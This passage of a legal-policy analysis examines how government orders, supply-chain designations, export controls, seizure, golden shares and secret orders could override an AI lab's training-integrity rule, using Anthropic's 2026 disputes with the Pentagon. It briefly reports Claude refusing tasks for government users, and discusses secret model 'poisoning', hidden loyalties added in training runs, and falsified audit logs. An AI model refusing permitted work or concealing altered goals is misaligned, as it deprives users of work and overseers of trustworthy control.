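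*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is probably the government's best precedent. A federal law cut funding to universities that denied military recruiters equal access, and law schools that opposed the military's policy on gay service members challenged it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, because the schools remained free to criticise the policy and nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for theirs. Likewise, nobody would think that a special version of Claude on a classified network spoke for Anthropic, and the company could publicly disagree with the order.

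Anthropic would answer that the law schools only had to let recruiters in, while it would have to write the training examples and reward the model for answers Anthropic thought were wrong. This is closer to *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), where the Court held that Colorado couldn't make a designer create wedding websites that expressed a message she rejected.

If a court treated retraining as compelled speech, the government would normally have to show a compelling reason for it and no less restrictive way to meet its need. Having other suppliers on its classified systems would seriously weaken the government's case, though it could reply that their models weren't good enough substitutes. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* mentions the Pentagon's continuing interest in Claude Mythos, which has advanced cybersecurity abilities.

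The wording of the Act is a safer first argument for the lab than the First Amendment, because courts generally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case by interpreting the statute. The First Amendment is still useful as a second argument.

### What an order would leave of the example rule

Suppose the lab loses and has to retrain its model. The order would override the example rule only where the lab couldn't follow both.

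A typical rated order specifies what the buyer wants and when. If the government ordered the lab to deliver, by June 1, a version of the model that would carry out surveillance tasks, the lab could still have two people sign for the training run and send the auditor a record of it. Signing takes very little time compared with retraining and testing a model, so the government would gain almost nothing by forbidding the signatures.

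The lab's rule would conflict with the order if one of the two signatories refused to sign. The lab would have to find another independent signatory or go ahead without the signature, because its own rule isn't a defence to a valid order. The signatories would therefore lose their veto over the change the government ordered. They could still check that the run did only what the order required, and refuse to sign if someone had used the run to add another change, such as a hidden loyalty to an executive.

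The log should also survive an ordinary order, since a rated order isn't automatically secret. But the log might show what the military wanted the model to do, and the government could make secrecy a condition of the order or classify the details. An auditor without a security clearance might then learn only that a run took place, or nothing at all.

The trust's consent wouldn't matter, because the lab would be departing from the rule without amending it. The rule would apply again to the next training run that the order didn't cover. Unless the order demanded otherwise, the lab could also retrain a separate copy for the government and leave the public model unchanged for other users.

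A lab could prepare for this by adding a clause to the example rule:

> If a formal government order conflicts with this rule, the company shall depart from the rule only as far as the order requires. It shall tell the trust, keep the ordered version separate from its other models, and log the training run, unless the law forbids it.

The clause would make it harder for the lab to use the shield to excuse going further than it had to. If the lab skipped the signatures when it could have obtained them, an auditor or customer could argue that the breach didn't result from complying with the order. The lab would reply that section 707 also covers acts that result "indirectly" from compliance, and a court might agree.

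The word "formal" matters because the lab's executives may want the change themselves. After *Eastern Air Lines*, they could try to rely on a friendly official's request to protect the company from damages. This clause would require them to get a written order and tell the trust about it, giving the trustees a chance to replace directors or go to court before the run began.

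## Exclusion from government work and export controls

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the government dropped its threat to compel the company under the Defense Production Act and shut it out of government work instead. Exclusion leaves a lab free to keep its rule if it can bear the lost business, whereas a lab that is legally compelled must obey or break the law.

The cost depends on how far the exclusion reaches. A government can stop buying a product, as any customer can. It can also forbid its contractors to use the product in government work, or to deal with the supplier at all. On February 27, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced all three measures against Anthropic. Hegseth went beyond Trump's order to federal agencies and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".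 Taken literally, that ban covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

A government that excludes a company can also order it to keep working during the transition. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the department moved to another supplier, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Dario Amodei had already offered to help with the move, so nobody tested the threat.

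### Two statutes with different tests

On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of title 10, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey 2026) explains that a company challenging a section 4713 exclusion petitions the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to challenge the designation in two courts, and it filed both cases on March 9.

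| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the Pentagon used it to block | Anthropic's supply of national security systems | Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon |
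| Where the supplier sues | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |
| Outcome | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld by two votes to one on September 25 |

Both laws required Hegseth to find that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Section 4713 normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, but Hegseth found an urgent national security interest and acted at once.

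The difference in wording decided much of what followed. A company that openly refuses to let its product do certain things is hard to describe as an adversary, but it is plainly a "person" and arguably manipulates its own product.

### The San Francisco ruling

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the two February announcements. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She gives her reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

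The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it could do neither. It hands over a finished model, which then stays the same, and it can't see what the Pentagon asks the model. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

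The government then narrowed its case to the risk that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many suppliers could do this and that the government had given no concrete reason to suspect Anthropic. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. In her view, asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly doesn't make a supplier a potential adversary of the United States.

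Lin also found serious procedural faults. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael held a different post. Hegseth had told Congress that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the security rationale looked like a pretext.

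The constitutional part of the ruling concerned retaliation. Under the First Amendment, the government can't punish a company for speaking on a public matter. If the company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment, the government must prove that it would have done the same anyway. Anthropic pointed to Hegseth's complaint about its "arrogance" and to Michael's remark that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't accept this. The limits had been in Anthropic's terms for two years, during which the Pentagon had granted the company a top secret facility clearance, and the first threat of a designation came after the dispute became public.

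Courts give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that a ban covering every agency and companies' private dealings went far beyond the decisions a customer makes, and would fail even the more lenient test. She also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government labelled it a danger. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision about the Chinese company Hesai, issued nine days earlier.

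The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its separate argument that Trump's directive exceeded the president's powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

Lin's decision protects a lab with a training rule from government punishment for defending that rule in public. She also made clear that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. A lab that wins such a case regains the right to compete for the contract, but the customer can still reject it because of the lab's terms.

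### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while it considered the section 4713 case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

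On September 25, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the ban on Anthropic. He began with the word "manipulate", which he read as requiring no bad motive. According to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, he defined it as "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which controls how the product works. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the court treated this as manipulation within the plain meaning of the law. Katsas called it a "certainty" that Anthropic would manipulate Claude, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

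He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". But the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

To connect the training to a danger, Katsas cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users and a disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports that Anthropic filed with the court identified that operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* recounts that he wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage".

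In this court too, the government had given up its claim that it could lose control of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. This is hard to reconcile with the San Francisco case, where the government said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have avoided exclusion by accepting the terms. A lab under this kind of pressure has a strong reason to give up its rule if doing so would end the exclusion, but much less to gain if the government would still distrust it.

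The best argument for the ruling is the practical one that a commander whose system refuses an order has the same problem whatever the supplier intended. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes this argument, saying that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is a reason for the Pentagon to buy something else, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors to use the product as well. A contractor could, however, build the same model into a system that the Pentagon relies on.

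### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read the law too broadly. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from a US company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that a contractor must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She had already called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, as Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported.

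The text supports both readings. Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law, where the 2010 law has "an adversary", which suggests that it wanted the newer law to cover more people. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often use the earlier words in a list to interpret a general word at the end. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a narrower threat.

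Henderson's argument is stronger, mainly because the majority's definition has no obvious limit, since every software company arranges and controls how its product works. The requirement that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure would suffice would limit the law's reach, but courts defer heavily to the Pentagon on that question.

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", that Hegseth bypassed the required notice, and that the panel departed from the court's own precedents on fair procedure. It also says the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation. Its supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed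 the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but a split panel and a new statute make a rehearing more likely than usual.

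### Limits on use and rules on training

The dispute was mainly about how customers could use a finished model. Anthropic restricted its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The example rule governs who may change the model, and a lab can have either kind of rule without the other.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the use policy for the Pentagon's version of Claude as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The refusals that the government repeatedly cited to the court occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that anyone at the agency had suspected malice.

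Training became important because a lab can use it to build a contractual limit into the model itself. Under Katsas's reasoning, it seems to be enough that the lab has trained in other limits and might do the same with the disputed one, even if it hasn't yet done so.

It is unclear how much retraining the Pentagon's terms would have required. Özden (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* that Anthropic would have had to create new models that would carry out the two forbidden uses. Lin's finding about the contract suggests that new terms, without retraining, might have been enough for at least some of what the Pentagon wanted. Nobody has published tests of how often the government version refuses such work.

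The example rule itself seems unlikely to get a lab excluded, because it doesn't forbid any task and so wouldn't cause a weapon to fail. The signatures and the outside log would also address the government's narrower fear of a secret change to a future model better than a supplier's assurances can.

But the two signatories can also refuse a change the Pentagon has asked for, and officials may see that as a veto over the military. In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits if the department called for permission in real time. A lab with the example rule should avoid any such arrangement. It could promise that the signatories will decide only before a model is delivered, give the government the fingerprint of that version,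 and let an auditor with a security clearance show officials the log. The Pentagon would then have good evidence of what it had bought. The D.C. Circuit's majority might still uphold an exclusion, because it treated the supplier's power to train the next version as sufficient grounds.

The ruling also gives labs a reason to be less open about the limits they train into their models. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", so a lab that publishes such limits is giving the government evidence for excluding it. A lab that wants defense work may train in fewer limits or describe them less fully. The government would presumably welcome fewer limits, but less complete descriptions would not help anyone who has to rely on the model.

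### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

Anthropic's direct loss was small. Its two-year Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, roughly 0.2% of its annual revenue rate, which Harris and Cho put at more than $47 billion in May 2026.

The indirect loss could have been far larger. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defense. These figures come from Anthropic, a party to the case, and the largest assume that every measure took effect. Lin's first order stopped most of the measures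 after about four weeks.

The surviving exclusion is narrower, covering the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, and doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. Contractors still have to find out where they use Claude and be careful about what they certify, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises, and some will find it easier to stop using Claude altogether.

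Other effects favored Anthropic. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on February 28, and many people reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Parts of the government also still wanted Anthropic's products. In April, while the Pentagon exclusion was in force, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and Amodei was discussing further cooperation with the White House.

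Anthropic kept both restrictions, but it had already agreed during the negotiations to drop most of its other limits on military use, so it did yield to pressure on terms it valued less. Its rivals conceded more. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and his demand for any lawful use applied to their contracts too. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff.

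Excluding Anthropic from government work did not change its rule, but it moved the work to companies with fewer limits. Anthropic could absorb the loss because so little of its business came from the government. For a lab that earned half its revenue from defense contractors, exclusion would be much closer to a command, and investors would probably press the lab to give in.

### The export controls of June 2026

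Export controls also let the government affect Anthropic's other customers. On June 9 Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies, and Fable 5 for the general public. Harris and Cho report that three days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to restrict access to both models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models.

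US export law requires a licence to send certain technology abroad. It can also treat giving that technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which explains why the order applied to people in the United States. A company that sells access online often doesn't know its users' nationality, and an American business customer may have foreign staff. That is probably why Americans also lost access to the models when the order restricted only foreigners.

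Unlike the Pentagon's exclusion, the order was a command, but it governed access to the models and didn't require Anthropic to retrain them. Under the example rule, there would have been no training run to sign for or log, and nothing for the trust to consent to. Anthropic still held the weights, and the models' goals were unchanged. The rule would have remained intact, although the models it protected brought in no revenue for 18 days.

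Such an order is also harder to fight in court than a supply-chain designation. Much of Lin's ruling was based on the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, and Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from most of that law. A lab could still bring constitutional claims, such as retaliation. But it would have to keep the model switched off in the meantime, because wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act.

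The controls give the government strong leverage to seek a change in training. It could offer to lift them once the lab had retrained the model, without ordering the lab to do so. The two signatories could refuse to sign, but the model would then stay off the market. If they signed, the log would record a properly approved change, and the trust would have no amendment to veto.

How long a lab could hold out depends on how much of its business the controls cover. At its May rate, Anthropic was earning about $2.3 billion every 18 days from all its products. The June controls affected two models that were three days old, so they must have cost it much less than that. Controls on every Claude model would have put nearly all of its revenue at risk, and few labs could go without that much revenue for long.

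Switching the model off would also hurt the government, because American companies and agencies would lose it along with everyone else while foreign competitors kept selling theirs. Export controls are of little use once a lab has published its weights, because copies are already abroad. A government that wants to use a model itself gains nothing by keeping it switched off. If the lab still refused to retrain it, officials would need to obtain the weights.

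## Seizure, state ownership and secret orders

If the US government seized a lab's model weights, it could retrain the model without the lab's consent. The example rule binds only the lab, so it wouldn't stop the government. But the Supreme Court decided in 1952, in a case about steel mills, that the president has no general power to seize private property.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a strike after months of failed wage talks. President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents kept running the mills, but now for the government and under Sawyer's direction.

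The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No act authorised the seizure, and when Congress rewrote labour law in 1947 it had rejected a proposal to allow such seizures. Black also held that the president's command of the armed forces didn't let him take private property to prevent a strike. Sawyer returned the mills, and the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

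Courts now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories:

- If Congress has authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the law is uncertain.
- If the act conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he needs a constitutional power that Congress can't override.

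Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had set other procedures for taking property and Truman had not followed them.

If the president seized a lab's weights without a statute, the lab would argue that its case was the same as *Youngstown* (1952), where the Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it. Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act expire in 1953 and kept only narrower powers. The government could reply that letting a power expire is different from forbidding its use. It could also cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), where the Court upheld a president's suspension of private claims against Iran partly because Congress had long tolerated similar settlements. The lab has the better argument, since presidents have no comparable history of taking over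 software.

### What emergency laws add

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares a national emergency must name the statutes he is relying on. Each statute has its own limits, so the declaration doesn't let him seize whatever he needs.

The Selective Service Act of 1948 comes closest to covering an AI lab. It lets the president order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If a company doesn't fill the order, he can take possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and have a government agency run it, for fair compensation. He doesn't need a war or a declared emergency. Truman could have tried to use this law in 1952, but his lawyers admitted he had not met its conditions.

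A data centre might count as a facility. But the law covers "articles or materials", and a lab could argue that a model it sells as an online service is neither. It could add that a model it also sells to banks and schools isn't exclusively for the armed forces. Both arguments would be weaker for a special military version that the lab hands over as a file. No court appears to have decided either point.

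Other emergency statutes fit less well. The Communications Act lets the president take control of wire communication facilities during war or a threat of war, which might reach a lab's network connections but probably not its weights. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, but confiscate it only in narrow circumstances connected with armed hostilities or an attack on the United States.

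Congress could pass a law authorising the seizure of model weights. The president's power to seize them would then fall in Jackson's strongest category, and the lab could probably contest only the compensation.

### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this clause, so a lab could claim compensation for its weights even if copyright didn't cover them. Courts usually award fair market value, based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain.

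Measuring compensation by the lab's loss could make a copy of the weights cheap for the government. Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion, and its value falls to $90 billion after the government takes a copy but lets the lab keep selling access. The government would owe $10 billion, even if developing a similar model would have cost it $50 billion. If the government also stopped the lab from using the weights, it could owe close to $100 billion.

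The lab would normally seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, which generally can't order the government to return the weights. Any payment would go to the company and ultimately to its creditors and shareholders. A trust whose special share has no economic rights could expect little or nothing, and people affected by the retrained model would have no claim for the taking. Compensation would therefore make seizure more expensive without preserving the lab's training rules.

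### Nexperia: control without seizure

In 2025, the Dutch government took extensive control of Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen, without seizing its property or buying a share. Nexperia supplies carmakers and belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech. On September 30, the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had invoked before. He said Nexperia had serious governance failings and feared that its technology and production would leave Europe.

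For up to a year, Nexperia couldn't move or change its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without approval, and the minister could block or reverse the company's decisions. Ordinary production could continue.

Separately, Nexperia executives asked a company court in Amsterdam to intervene. The court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had also founded Wingtech. It gave a new director a deciding vote and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent custodian. The court's measures did more than the minister's order to change who ran the company.

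China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips, and carmakers warned that they would have to halt production. Karremans suspended his order on November 19 after China began to allow some exports again. The court case continued, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

A similar order at an AI lab would not repeal the example rule or start a training run. It might help the rule by stopping a buyer from moving the weights abroad. But it could also stop the lab from giving a copy of the weights to a trust or dividing the encryption key among outsiders, because both would transfer assets. The court's measures could affect the rule more directly, since new managers could replace the signatories.

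### The government's shares in Intel and U.S. Steel

The US government has more often gained influence by acquiring shares. The chipmaker Intel had been due to receive federal grants for its factories. Its *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that the Commerce Department made $8.9 billion of these payments conditional on receiving up to 433 million shares, about 10% of the company.

The stake gives the government very little formal power. Intel described it as passive, with no board seat and no right to information. The department must vote as Intel's board recommends, with some exceptions, including any vote that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. The department also received warrants to buy another 240 million shares at $20 each if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrants make selling that business more expensive but don't let the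 government veto the sale.

The special share in U.S. Steel carries much more power. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, needed President Trump's approval to buy U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion in June 2025. He gave it on condition that the government receive a golden share. The government can use this share to appoint one director and to block decisions such as moving the headquarters, sending jobs abroad or closing certain plants (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). The share pays no dividends, and the government can't transfer it.

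The charter protects these rights with the wording that preferred stockholders relied on in *Avatex*. It forbids the company to act without consent "by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise", a clause quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that any act without that consent is void from the start. While Trump is president, he or someone he designates must give the consent. Under any other president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments, Spotlight PA (2025) reported.

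The government's power to block U.S. Steel's decisions soon worked as a power to give orders, because blocking a plant's shutdown meant the company had to keep it running. In September 2025, U.S. Steel told 800 workers at its Granite City, Illinois, plant that steel production would stop in November, though it would keep paying them. Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, phoned the chief executive and said Trump would use the golden share to prevent this. The company reversed its decision within days.

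### What a golden share would do to the example rule

A stake like the one in Intel would give the government little voting power over the example rule. At Anthropic, 10% of the Class A shares would carry about 5% of the vote on general matters. The government would have more influence as a regulator and a customer, and Intel warned its investors about those powers. A stockholder vote on the rule might fall within the exception for votes that harm relations with the government, so officials would be free to vote against the rule.

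The effect of a golden share would depend on which decisions it covered. If the lab needed the government's consent to amend the training rule, the rule would be harder to repeal, because executives would have to persuade both the trust and the government. If the share let the government block any refusal to supply the government, the result could be like Granite City, and the lab would have to deliver a model it had wanted to withhold. A right to approve the signatories or the auditor would let officials influence who applied the rule without changing its text.

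Even one government-appointed director could be useful to the government, because Delaware law gives directors broad access to company records, which would include the lab's copy of the training log. *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to the U.S. Steel board. Such a director might notice executives tampering with a model, but would be poorly placed to object if the government wanted the change.

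U.S. Steel's charter gives powers to a politician by name, and similar wording would be especially worrying at an AI lab. It could let one politician veto changes to whose orders a model follows, and a training-integrity rule is meant to limit that kind of control.

A trust might not be able to stop a lab from issuing a golden share, because many charters let the board create new preferred stock and set its terms without a stockholder vote. To prevent this, the trust would need a right to veto any new share with special powers over training.

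### Proposals to take stakes in AI labs

Several people proposed public ownership of AI labs in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most far-reaching plan, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on June 18. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, equal to half the equity of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a commission would manage the shares and use their votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the commission's seven members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

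Half of Anthropic's Class A stock would carry only about 25% of the vote on general matters, because the founders' share carries 50.1%. But in an op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also called for equal representation on each company's board. If the law required that, the trust would lose its board majority. The commission might still support the example rule, since it would have a duty to protect the public. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing.

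Sam Altman's proposal was smaller. The Financial Times reported in July that he was suggesting that each leading AI company give the government 5% of its equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026) notes that Altman's earlier suggestions of public equity did not include the board seats that Sanders wanted. Anthropic and the administration denied that they had discussed a stake in Anthropic.

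In an interview published on October 1, Trump ruled out nationalising the labs. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the interviewers asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that". He set out no terms, but the administration has made such deals before. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank. A Cato analyst says that Congress did not approve this investment strategy.

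Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with measures such as equity stakes, dependence on government contracts and national-security vetoes rather than outright seizure, and so is already under way. That definition is very broad, since governments use contracts and vetoes in many industries they don't intend to own. But Kalash is right to consider these powers together, because a government can influence a lab's training without owning the lab. He suggests that governments could hold small non-voting stakes, which would leave the example rule formally unchanged.

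### Apple, the FBI and the iPhone

A government can also order a company to change its product. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, so the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would turn off the erase feature, remove the delays between guesses and let a computer enter passcodes.

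The FBI might have been able to write the software itself, but it still needed Apple to sign it with the company's secret cryptographic key, because iPhones reject system software without Apple's signature.

The government relied on the All Writs Act. In 1977 the Supreme Court had ruled that a judge could use it to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The government said its request concerned one phone and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises.

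Apple answered that Congress had considered such duties and chosen not to impose them. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It also argued that an order to write code compelled speech, and that prosecutors would demand the same tool for many other phones.

No appeals court decided who was right. The day before a hearing in March, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it said it had the data and dropped the case. It had also appealed the New York magistrate's refusal to order Apple's help with another phone, but withdrew that appeal in April after someone supplied the passcode.

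An AI lab already retrains its models regularly, so it would find it harder than Apple to argue that the work was too burdensome. It could still make Apple's other arguments. The dispute also shows how much publicity can help a company. Because the California order was public, Apple could explain its objections to customers, and other technology companies could support it in court.

### The British notice to Apple

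Apple had no such freedom in the United Kingdom. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to be able to hand over data when officials have the necessary warrant. The notice can require the operator to remove encryption that the operator itself has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and neither the operator nor its staff may reveal the notice's existence without a minister's permission.

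In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the British government had sent Apple a notice demanding access to encrypted backups belonging to users anywhere in the world. Apple didn't confirm this. Later that month it withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users, saying it had never built a back door and never would. Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for surveillance complaints. The government asked to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April.

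In August, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported in October that ministers had issued a new notice, limited to British users' data.

The Act defines a telecommunications operator so broadly that the term may cover a company that runs a chatbot. A notice could then require the lab to make certain users' conversations available. The notice would be a much weaker basis for changing a model's loyalties, because its purpose is to help officials obtain communications and data.

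### How secrecy defeats an outside log

If a lawful order forbids the lab from disclosing a training run, the lab can't record the run truthfully in the outside auditor's log. It can keep the secret in two ways, which have very different effects.

The lab could leave the run out of the log. The auditor might then notice that the released model's fingerprint doesn't match the last version in the log, and would know that something had happened. Some internet companies have used a similar method, called a warrant canary. They regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders, and remove it if they receive one. US courts have not settled whether the government can force a company to keep publishing such a statement after it becomes false.

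Alternatively, the lab could record the run under a false description, such as a routine update to improve the model's coding. The fingerprint would match and the entry would have two signatures. Customers would be worse off than with no log, because the auditor would be vouching for a secretly altered model.

The clause would require the lab to tell the trust about a conflicting government order only where the law allows disclosure, so it wouldn't help when the order must be kept secret. Choosing an auditor with a security clearance wouldn't be enough either, because a clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but the government still decides which ones to share.

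A company may be able to refuse an order by closing its service. Ladar Levison closed his encrypted email service, Lavabit, in August 2013 after the FBI demanded its encryption keys under a court order he couldn't discuss. He had already handed over the keys, under threat of daily fines, and the government could have used them to read other customers' messages. Few large labs could afford to close their services.

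### What Chinese law can require

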